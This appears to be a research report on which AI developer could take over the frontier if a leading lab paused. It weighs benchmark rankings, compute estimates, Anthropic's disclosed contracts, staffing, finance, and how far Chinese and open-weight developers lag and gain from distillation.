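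The Artificial Analysis scores also depend on settings. On GDP.pdf, one of the nine tests in its index, Neon scored 33.4% at high effort but 28.0% at xhigh, which should be the stronger setting. When a question triggers a safety filter, some models fall back to an older model, so the score reflects both models' answers. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 had fallen back to Claude Opus 4.8 on 9% of the questions in one test.

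**The leading model depends on the work.** Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* compared the two September leaders on nine benchmarks. Astra led on five and Fable 5.1 on four.

| Work | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific work in a terminal | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| Coding | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Automating business processes | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Hard academic questions, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% |
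| Office work (rating from head-to-head comparisons) | 1562 | 1662 |

By November, Neon had a rating of 1700 for office work on the same test and led in presentation quality. In mathematics, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult problems. No later model can beat that by much, so the benchmark is no longer useful for ranking models.

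If the concern is a particular dangerous ability, the relevant ranking is the one for that ability. Epoch publishes a separate cybersecurity index, on which Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 171 in October and the best open-weight model trailed by six or seven months. A developer that looks well behind on the general index could be level with the leader on the ability in question.

A model that carries out long tasks runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, manages its memory and decides when to try again. Artificial Analysis tested Neon in Google's Antigravity and the Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code, so its coding scores reflect the harness as well as the model. Neon's one-point lead in coding could therefore come from Antigravity rather than the model. Journal du Net found that OpenAI and Anthropic rarely run tests under identical conditions, so its September comparison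 kept only results obtained with similar reasoning settings and harnesses, and added four independent benchmarks.

Developers also choose their comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts the company's model 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) found that OpenAI's score covered all 122 tasks and Anthropic's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which Fable 5.2 used a fallback model. The two models also ran at different effort settings. The published figures don't show whether including the nine harder tasks would have raised or lowered Anthropic's score.

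The rankings mostly leave out unreleased models. This is their most serious gap for anyone asking who would take over, because the frontier includes those models. Epoch's June data include an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind, but no general score for either.

Public rankings can understate a developer's position when they omit its unreleased models. In April 2026, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from general release, the model scored 159.2 on the company's own version of the ECI, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Anthropic's best generally available model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 155.9 on Epoch's index. If the two scales match, which is uncertain, Anthropic was about 12 weeks further along than its public models suggested. Epoch's cybersecurity index does include Mythos Preview, at 165, three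 points above OpenAI's best model that month.

A simple correction allows for this. Suppose the leader keeps a finished model inside the company for h₁ months before releasing it, and the rival keeps its own for h₂ months. Then:

true lag = public lag + h₁ − h₂

If both developers wait equally long before releasing a model, the public lag equals the true lag. Suppose the public lag is 2.6 months. If the leader waits four months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and the rival waits one, the true lag is 5.6 months, and the leader can pause for much longer without losing the frontier than the rankings imply. If the leader waits one month and the rival four, the true lag is −0.4 months, so the supposed leader is already slightly behind. Outsiders rarely know how long either developer waited until long afterwards. They are especially likely to misjudge the lag during a release hold, when the leader's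 public score stays the same while its internal models may keep improving.

### How long a ranking stays useful

If the leader paused for a few weeks, the public ranking would be good evidence of who would take over. A rival that releases something during a six-week pause has usually started work on it before the pause, so its latest models are a fair guide to what is coming. In late November 2026, the ranking suggested that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were close enough to lead within weeks. It was not precise enough to order them, because a change of setting or one new release is enough to erase a gap of a few points on either index.

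The same ranking is weak evidence of who would lead after a year-long pause. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was first of the 147 models that Epoch tracked when it came out on 18 November 2025. A year later it was 55th of 240, and the best score had risen by 20 points. Google was still among the top three developers, so the ranking of companies held up better than the ranking of models, but it gave almost no indication of Meta's later progress. Meta's best model in November 2025 was about 20 points behind the frontier, or well over a year at the usual pace. In April 2026 Meta's Muse Spark reduced the gap to six points.

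Over a year-long pause, a developer's chance of reaching the frontier depends less on its last release than on the chips, money and researchers it can put into the next one. Anyone who had ruled out Meta, for example, would have been judging it by a model it was about to replace.

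## Compute, money and staff: who could train the next leading model

Developers have already ordered most of the chips that will train next year's models. Anthropic usually books its computing power, or compute, 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). A rival that hears of a pause therefore can't buy enough compute to take the lead within a few weeks, but over a year it can plan, train and release a new generation of models. How good those models are depends on how much compute the rival can use, whether its staff know how to use it, and how it pays for both.

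### Chips a lab can use

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. To convert another chip, Epoch AI divides that chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. By this measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips are equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users*, 2026).

The table combines the end-2025 estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with the end-2024 estimates in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Both sets of estimates cover research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

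| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI probably had the most compute at the end of 2025, but the estimate for DeepMind is uncertain enough that DeepMind could have had more. Epoch thinks Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI.

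The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch used the mix of chips Nvidia was selling to estimate how many chips that power would run. As a check, Epoch made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and got 1.64 million, close to the first.

Anthropic had published no such figure, so Epoch relied on a leaked OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch widened its range because OpenAI had an interest in that comparison. It also assumed that about half of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2, an Amazon chip that does less computation per watt. The memo put Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025, only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added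 most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips.

For Google, the difficulty is separating the chips that the company owns from the ones that its AI laboratory can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total. (All Chinese companies together own about 5%.) Epoch estimates that 69% of Google's chips were up and running at the end of 2025. Half of those served Google Cloud, which rents chips to other companies, Anthropic among them, and also runs Google's own models for business customers. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall:

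5.0 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.6 million

Meta's figure involves a similar guess. The company owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, but it uses many of them to choose the posts and advertisements people see on its social networks. Epoch assumes that about half of the working chips went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's frontier AI division, with a range of 33% to 80%.

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the computing capacity they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

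Only usable compute matters in a short pause, but ownership also matters in a long one because an owner can move chips from one use to another. If Google raised DeepMind's share of its working chips from 46% to 67%, the top of Epoch's range, DeepMind would gain about 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than xAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Google would lose rental income and perhaps advertising revenue. OpenAI would have to outbid other customers for the same amount of compute.

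These estimates are almost a year old, and all five developers have expanded since. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 bill, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives a November figure for Anthropic of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch finds that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic spends the same amount in the fourth quarter, it will have spent about $29 billion in 2026, a little under three-fifths of OpenAI's plan. Some of that money bought short-term capacity at high prices, so spending is only a rough guide to the number of chips.

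xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, whose two Colossus sites near Memphis held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026. In May, SpaceX agreed to rent all of the first site and part of the second to Anthropic, which left roughly 1.1 million for xAI. SpaceX was due to rent about 280,000 more to Google from October.

### What happens to a paused leader's chips

Who could train the next leading model depends on the kind of pause. Anthropic is the easiest leader to study because it had to publish its contracts. It filed its S-1, the prospectus a US company publishes before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later.

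During a training pause, the leader would keep its chips and use them for other work. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute bill on serving customers and at least 66% on research, training and its own use of Claude, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool, so it could move chips between these uses. Delaying one big training run would free only part of the 66%, because final runs take a minority of research compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

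Anthropic could easily use the chips freed by a training pause. Its customers wanted more than it could supply, and in the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity, which costs much more than its long-term contracts. Moving even half of its research capacity to customers would more than double the capacity available to serve them. A training pause would therefore give rivals no chips, and they might face a competitor with more to sell. A hold on releases would free fewer chips, since training would continue.

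A full halt is different because the leader may no longer want the chips, or may no longer be able to pay for them. These are the five largest contracts that Anthropic has disclosed, with the Google figure from the amended filing:

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (Google's TPU chips) | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | No |
| Google | About $121 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach |
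| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only for a serious breach or late delivery |

Anthropic would save little by pausing because of its contract with Amazon. If it uses less than it has promised to buy, it must pay Amazon the difference, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. It would therefore have no financial reason to give the capacity back early, and could leave the chips idle or run safety research on them.

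If Anthropic paused, it could keep paying its commitments for between one and two years with no revenue, not counting salaries, and for longer if it went on selling existing models. At the end of September it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and about $70 billion of its commitments falls due within 12 months. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. A leader with this much cash could therefore pause without losing its chips to rivals at once.

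SpaceX is the exception. Either side can end its contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. SpaceX could therefore take back chips for xAI during a pause, even if Anthropic wanted to keep them, but it would lose up to $3.1 billion a month in rent.

If Anthropic ran out of money during a pause, existing agreements set out which companies could step in. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors are buying more than a gigawatt of TPU chips and leasing them to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale. Anthropic is to house the chips in data centres it gets through a company called Fluidstack, and at one of those sites Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

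Google designed the TPU and trains its own models on it, so it could use these machines sooner than anyone else. At the efficiency of Google's existing fleet, a gigawatt of them is about a million H100-equivalents, nearly two-thirds of what DeepMind used at the end of 2025. Google has also invested in Anthropic and collects a fee on the Claude models it sells through its cloud, so it would lose a lot if Anthropic failed. Anthropic warned investors that depending on so few partners "creates complex dynamics", according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

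If the leader paused, buyers would quickly take the chips it freed. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry isn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even with record spending, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the rise in rental prices in early 2026 at about 30%. Nvidia chips suit almost every developer, but some buyers would have to adapt their software before using Amazon's Trainium chips. Those suit mainly Anthropic, although OpenAI has agreed to adopt them.

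The size of the gain is easier to judge as time saved. If a rival's compute grows g-fold a year and it suddenly gets a fraction x more, it reaches a level that it would otherwise have reached later by:

months gained = 12 × ln(1 + x) / ln(g)

If Anthropic's whole fleet of chips at the end of 2025 had been divided among the other four developers in proportion to the compute they already had, each would have had 24% more. That is just under two months of growth if compute increases fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. If Google had taken the whole fleet, it would have gained 75%, or nearly five months of growth. These figures exaggerate the effect on models, because progress also depends on ideas and people, but they give a rough upper limit on how much a rival could speed up from the chips alone. Five months would matter to a leader that was only a month or two ahead.

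Who could take over depends on which developer is leading. If OpenAI paused, its chips would go to the highest bidder, because its main suppliers don't run leading laboratories. Anthropic would be an obvious bidder, since it is already short of capacity. If Google or Meta paused, the parent company would keep the chips and could use them for advertising or rent them out.

### Staff

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That was around 170% more than a year earlier, which implies about 2,000 in September 2025. Headcount is a poor guide to who could build the next model. Epoch AI, which tracks job advertisements at OpenAI and Anthropic, found in March that roles in selling products were rising fast. Much of Anthropic's growth in staff may therefore have little to do with research.

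Ordinary programming is also becoming less scarce. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Epoch found that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers used had recently been doubling about every month. A laboratory with plenty of compute and a good model can use them to replace some engineers.

Developers are probably still short of people who can judge which experiments are worth the compute, which results from a small model will hold for a large one, and what to do when a large training run goes wrong. Most research compute goes into experiments, so a few people who choose them well can save a developer a lot of compute. Skill in low-level work on a particular chip is also scarce, especially for Trainium, which few companies use at scale.

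Staff can move much faster than chips. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, most employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned within days. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led an OpenAI team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned in protest at the company's priorities and joined Anthropic the same month.

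Building a leading model with those people takes longer. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). Anthropic first led Epoch's index in June 2024, about three years later. A team that starts from nothing has to raise money, rent chips and find customers as well as train models.

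Meta is a better guide to what an established rival could do. In 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered leading researchers enormous pay packages. Meta also spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, who now leads Meta's core model team. Less than a year after the hiring began, the company released a model that closed most of its gap to the frontier. Meta was also adding compute, so the whole gain can't be credited to the new staff.

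Researchers have little reason to leave during a pause of a few weeks, and the leader can give them other work, as Anthropic did when it moved staff to safety. In a long halt, the people who most want to keep building would probably leave first and join whichever rival offered the most compute, while more cautious researchers would be more likely to stay. Rivals could therefore gain the leader's methods without its caution, although some of those who left would bring both. Anthropic's staff also hold options on 1.77 billion shares, so a halt that cut the share price would weaken one of their main reasons to stay.

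### Revenue and access to capital

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or about $68 billion a year. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) put OpenAI's annual rate near $50 billion, while a September Axios report based on unnamed sources put it near $70 billion. At either rate, both companies can pay for a large share of their compute from revenue.

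Google and Meta can draw on profits from their older businesses, but those profits no longer cover all their spending. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that five technology companies, including Google and Meta, spent $230 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier. Google's investment now exceeds the cash from its operations for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. It has to borrow or sell shares to keep up this pace, which it can do far more cheaply than a young company.

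The young companies have also found lenders. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the programme when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders accepted Anthropic's promise to pay rent as security, with suppliers such as Broadcom covering part of the risk. They accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom guaranteed and asked for 8.5% on the unprotected part. Epoch concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to slow the leading developers in the near term.

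Over a few months, money therefore gives none of the top three candidates much advantage over the others. It matters more to the developer that pauses. Investors lent against future revenue, so a leader that stopped releasing models would find it harder to finance its next round of chips while still owing rent every month. Shareholders couldn't force it to start again, at least at Anthropic, where a single share held on behalf of the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

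The leader's spending can help fund a rival. Once all the chips are delivered, Anthropic, Google and a smaller company, Reflection AI, would together pay SpaceX about $4.2 billion a month to rent them, or $50 billion a year. That income could pay for more of xAI's own training. If Anthropic paused and cancelled its contract, xAI would get those chips back but lose about three-quarters of the rent.

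### Why Meta and xAI trailed

Compute alone would not have been enough to predict which of Anthropic, Meta and xAI would be ahead in 2026. At the end of 2024 each used between 200,000 and 250,000 H100-equivalents, and the differences were smaller than Epoch's margins of error. Eight months into 2026, Anthropic led Epoch's index, and Meta and xAI were five or six months behind.

Meta's rapid improvement after its hiring spree suggests that people and organisation had been holding it back more than hardware. It had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025 used only 32,000, and it never released the resulting model, Llama 4 Behemoth. Advertising also competed for its compute, and Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's investment would go to its core business.

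xAI's problem may have been partly one of timing. The company began only in 2023, had the smallest fleet of the five at the end of 2025, and got the second group of chips at its newer site by April 2026. Those chips had only a few months to contribute to Grok 4.6, which came out in August. Its owner's decision to rent so much capacity to Anthropic and Google points to a different weakness. SpaceX apparently judged that the rent was worth more than the extra experiments its own researchers could have run. An alternative reading is that SpaceX had simply built more than xAI needed at that moment and wanted the cash.

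Anthropic, by contrast, did better than its compute would suggest. Amodei said in February that the company was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players", as quoted in Tae Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Kim thought Anthropic would be hurt by underestimating demand, and its expensive short-term purchases in the third quarter support his view. It still tied for first place on Epoch's index in October.

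Part of the explanation is how the two companies divided their chips. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, or roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year. If Anthropic was already using two-thirds of its compute for the same purposes, it had nearly 800,000. OpenAI's advantage would then shrink from almost 50% in total compute to less than 15% in compute for research and training. Anthropic's share was probably somewhat lower than two-thirds, so the true advantage was between those two figures.

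Compute is better for identifying which developers could compete for the lead than for ranking them. With a million H100-equivalents, a laboratory could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. Every developer in the table therefore has enough to train a large model, and extra chips mostly allow more experiments. The end-2025 estimates separated the three developers that were near the top in autumn 2026 from the two that trailed, but wrongly ranked Google ahead of Anthropic.

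### How much weight to give compute

A forecaster can mix two estimates of each rival's chance of taking the lead, one from the current ranking and one from its share of the rivals' compute. If w is the weight on compute:

chance = (1 − w) × chance from ranking + w × share of compute

Suppose Anthropic pauses and the ranking gives Meta a 2% chance of taking over. Meta had about 20% of the four remaining developers' combined compute at the end of 2025.

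| Length of pause | Weight on compute | Meta's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.1 | 4% |
| Six months | 0.25 | 6.5% |
| Twelve months | 0.5 | 11% |

The weights are judgements, because there are too few cases to measure them. At three months the weight is low because a rival will mostly release what it has already trained. In six months, extra chips can improve a model through more experiments and further training, but a developer might not finish a new generation started from scratch. By twelve months, chips already on order will have arrived and newly hired researchers will have had time to use them. Even then the weight shouldn't be much above half, given how poor a guide compute was to Meta, xAI and Anthropic at the end of 2024.

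Comparing shares of compute also assumes that every chip is equally productive. If Meta still gets half as much from a chip as its rivals do, its effective share is about 11% and its chance of leading after a year falls to between 6% and 7%. For xAI, even the number of chips is uncertain, because it depends on whether SpaceX renews or ends its contract with Anthropic once the fixed periods run out in early 2027.

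## Open-weight and Chinese developers as successors

Opponents of a US slowdown often expect a Chinese company, rather than another American one, to take the lead eventually. They assume Chinese developers would continue at the same speed. Whether they are right depends on how far behind those developers are and how much of their speed comes from copying the companies that would pause.

### Two groups that overlap

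Chinese developers include large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Most Chinese companies release their best models with open weights, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Some open-weight models come from elsewhere, such as Olmo 3, which is made by the Allen Institute for AI in the United States.

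Whether the successor releases its weights matters for the third premise of the replaceability argument, which is about how careful the successor would be. A Chinese company that took the lead with a closed model could still withdraw it or add protections later. If an open-weight developer took the lead, anyone could run a frontier model and remove its safeguards, however carefully the developer had tested it.

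### How far behind they are

Since 2023, every model at the top of the ECI has come from an American company. Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For open-weight models, it gives an average lag of four months since January 2026. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the two averages cover different periods, so the shorter lag doesn't mean that open-weight models are ahead of Chinese ones.

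The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4's 157 in March and GPT-5.5's 162 in April. Mantell and Stewart therefore put it six to seven months behind, though they warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. A joint assessment by the American and British governments judged another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, to be about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

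| Models compared | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight, since January 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch's cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3 | Government cyber assessment | About 6 months |

All the Epoch figures are backward-looking. The effect of a pause depends on how long the followers would need to catch up, which scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* This gap can be longer. The open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and at 26 days per point they would need nearly seven months to catch up.

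The gap may have widened since. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. At roughly 15 days a point, that 18-point gap is a lag of about nine months, which is also the upper end of the article's own estimate. The lag would be seven and a half months if Kimi were compared with Fable 5.2 at its second-highest effort setting.

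Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives a lower estimate, saying the gap has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three despite American chip export controls. That is hard to reconcile with the autumn scores, although a single strong Chinese release could temporarily narrow the gap that much.

The newsletter ChinaTalk puts the gap between American and Chinese models at nine months, two more than Epoch's average, because American companies often hold back finished models while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

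### How followers draft

Chinese developers are fast partly because they are following others. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after the way a cyclist rides close behind another to face less wind. The best-known kind is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The technique is common and often legitimate. The Allen Institute used it for Olmo 3, and some companies sell tools for it (CNAS, 2026). The dispute is over companies that distil a rival's model in breach of its terms of service.

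Through distillation, or training on a finished model's answers, a follower can skip much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Leading American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on methods related to reinforcement learning, up from about a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

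In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic had reported that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and that Alibaba collected 151 million of them.

Followers can also gain without using a rival's outputs. They can adopt efficiency methods that the leaders have already proved, read about promising techniques in blog posts, and wait for training material to get cheaper. ChinaTalk gives the hypothetical example of two identical laboratories, one of which waits a few months, buys the same datasets and practice tasks for a tenth of the price, and gets the same training results. Stealing a model's weights would help a follower far more than any of these methods.

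### The IFP estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that distillation cuts the American lead over Chinese developers by about half. According to ChinaTalk's account of the method, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, IFP expects that advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. Guided by the few published experiments, including DeepSeek's work with its R1 model, it estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months.

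Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months:

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

Recovering 6.5 months is then like gaining two doublings, or four times as many chips, which is how 80,000 Hours explains the result.

If distillation recovers 6.5 of 13 months, Chinese models should be 6.5 months behind, which is close to Epoch's average. This match is weaker support for the estimate than it looks, because many other factors could shift the gap in either direction, including talent, theft and American companies' habit of holding models back. If ChinaTalk is right that the true lag is nine months, and IFP is right that it would be 13 without drafting, then all kinds of drafting together shorten the lag by only four months. ChinaTalk thinks they shorten it by more than 6.5, which would require a gap of over 15 months without drafting.

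The conversion from compute to months is also uncertain. A separate IFP policy report puts the American compute advantage at 10 times and the current lead at about eight months, and says that stopping adversarial distillation could add about seven more, "per a US industry estimate". That would make the lead about 15 months, but the formula above gives only 11 months for a ten-fold advantage. The two ratios may cover different sets of chips, but the smaller advantage shouldn't come with the longer lead.

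The R1 experiments also don't closely match what Chinese companies do now. In DeepSeek's test, a small model learned mathematics from the company's own large model, with all of its reasoning available. A company distilling Claude wants to improve a large model at many kinds of work, and can't see the full reasoning. IFP notes that a student gains less the smaller it is relative to its teacher, so results from small students might understate what a large one can learn. But because DeepSeek's student had the full reasoning, its results might overstate what a company can learn from Claude.

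Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, doubts that distillation matters so much. Beren, who works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, says developers mostly use distilled data as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which produces the largest gains in capability. If so, followers still have to do the expensive reinforcement learning themselves. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* adds that the value of distillation changes over time. Claude's skill at long tasks made it especially useful to distil early in 2026, but the writer expected that skill to stand out less within months.

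Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. That puts the gain from distillation at almost three to almost six months, a little below IFP's estimate. Most published estimates of the gain fall between three and seven months, though they may share some of the same evidence.

### What a pause would do to the followers

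IFP's result can be turned into a simple model of a pause. If distillation closes half the gap, a follower is midway between the best model it can copy and the level its own resources would support, which is 13 months behind the frontier. Both normally advance by a month every month. If the models it copies stop improving, the follower advances only half as fast.

| Pause | Follower's lag at the start | Lag behind the frontier after six months |
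|---|---|---|
| Every American developer holds new releases but keeps training | 6.5 months | 9.5 months |
| Every American developer stops training but keeps selling its models | 6.5 months | 3.5 months |

**If every American developer holds its releases,** the followers have nothing new to copy and make three months of progress in six months, while the frontier advances by six. They fall further behind the frontier even as they get closer to the best model on sale. ChinaTalk expects a larger effect. It supposes that drafting is worth about six months and that American companies hold their models for an extra six, so Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of fresh models. Their lag behind the frontier would grow by up to six months rather than three. If they gained nothing from drafting, the lag would stay the same. Under any of these assumptions, they would not catch up with an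 unreleased frontier that keeps moving.

**If only the leader holds its releases**, followers can distil the second-placed developer's models instead. Those models trail the leader's only by the gap between the first two developers, so if the leader is 2.5 months ahead, followers lose at most 2.5 months, and about 1.25 under the halving model. If the top two are tied, as OpenAI and Anthropic were on the ECI in October, followers lose nothing. A hold by the leader alone therefore does little to slow followers, and it mostly fails to keep a dangerous ability from them unless the runner-up holds too.

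If American developers stop training but keep their models on sale, the followers close in. At half speed they need 13 months to reach the frozen frontier, though they might need only 6.5 if copying models that no longer improve is easier than the halving model assumes. Passing the frontier is harder, because nobody is ahead for them to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a laboratory with little compute to compete: develop better algorithms and data faster than richer rivals, replicate their innovations, or train on their models' outputs. Only the first offers a chance of overtaking. On IFP's figures, a Chinese developer could therefore take the lead about 13 months after a complete American stop. The estimate would be a little under six months on Khan's lowest figures and about 15 months on those in IFP's policy report.

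Catching up could shorten that time, because a company with a frontier model can use it to speed up its research. Epoch's writer acknowledges that catching up makes it easier to leapfrog later. But if only the leader stopped training, an American runner-up would reach the leader's level within weeks or months, well before any Chinese company.

Amodei's September essay set a tighter limit, arguing that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. That is right if Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If about half of the compute gap closes through copying, the limit is nearer to twice the measured lead, although the Chinese companies would draw close sooner. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody asked in Washington had a clear answer to how large a lead would be enough.

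A slowdown would reduce the lead less than a stop would. If a rule made American laboratories cut their compute by half, they would lose 3.25 months of the 13-month gap, by IFP's conversion. The followers, who close half of whatever gap remains, would then trail by about 4.9 months instead of 6.5. This is why ChinaTalk concludes that restricting compute would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

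Theft of model weights would change all of these calculations. IFP says AI companies cannot currently prevent well-resourced states from stealing them. A thief could reach the frontier in a day, even if the company were holding back the model's release, because the weights would still be on its servers.

### What limits Chinese developers' own resources

The 13-month figure depends on Chinese compute growing as quickly as American compute. The United States and its allies make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, by IFP's count. But the United States has access to only about 10 times as much as China, because Chinese companies buy some foreign chips legally, smuggle others and rent more in data centres abroad. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of next year. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced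 Nvidia chips in Thailand.

Renting chips has become harder for Chinese developers. The US Department of Commerce recently tightened its rules on data centres that rent to Chinese companies, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models as a result. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

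A national chip shortage might not stop one determined company, however. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that it is harder for export controls to affect individual training runs than a whole ecosystem. If China's leaders saw an American pause as an opening, they could try to concentrate the country's chips in one project. Comparing the average Chinese and American laboratories would then understate the threat.

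### Protections against distillation

American companies have started to make it harder for followers to distill their models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, look for signs of distillation in customers' requests, and check any reasoning that customers send back. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses, so failed attempts cost money. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. The company may give up 5–7% of its revenue as a result, or about $3–5 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. At OpenAI, testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to less than 1%.

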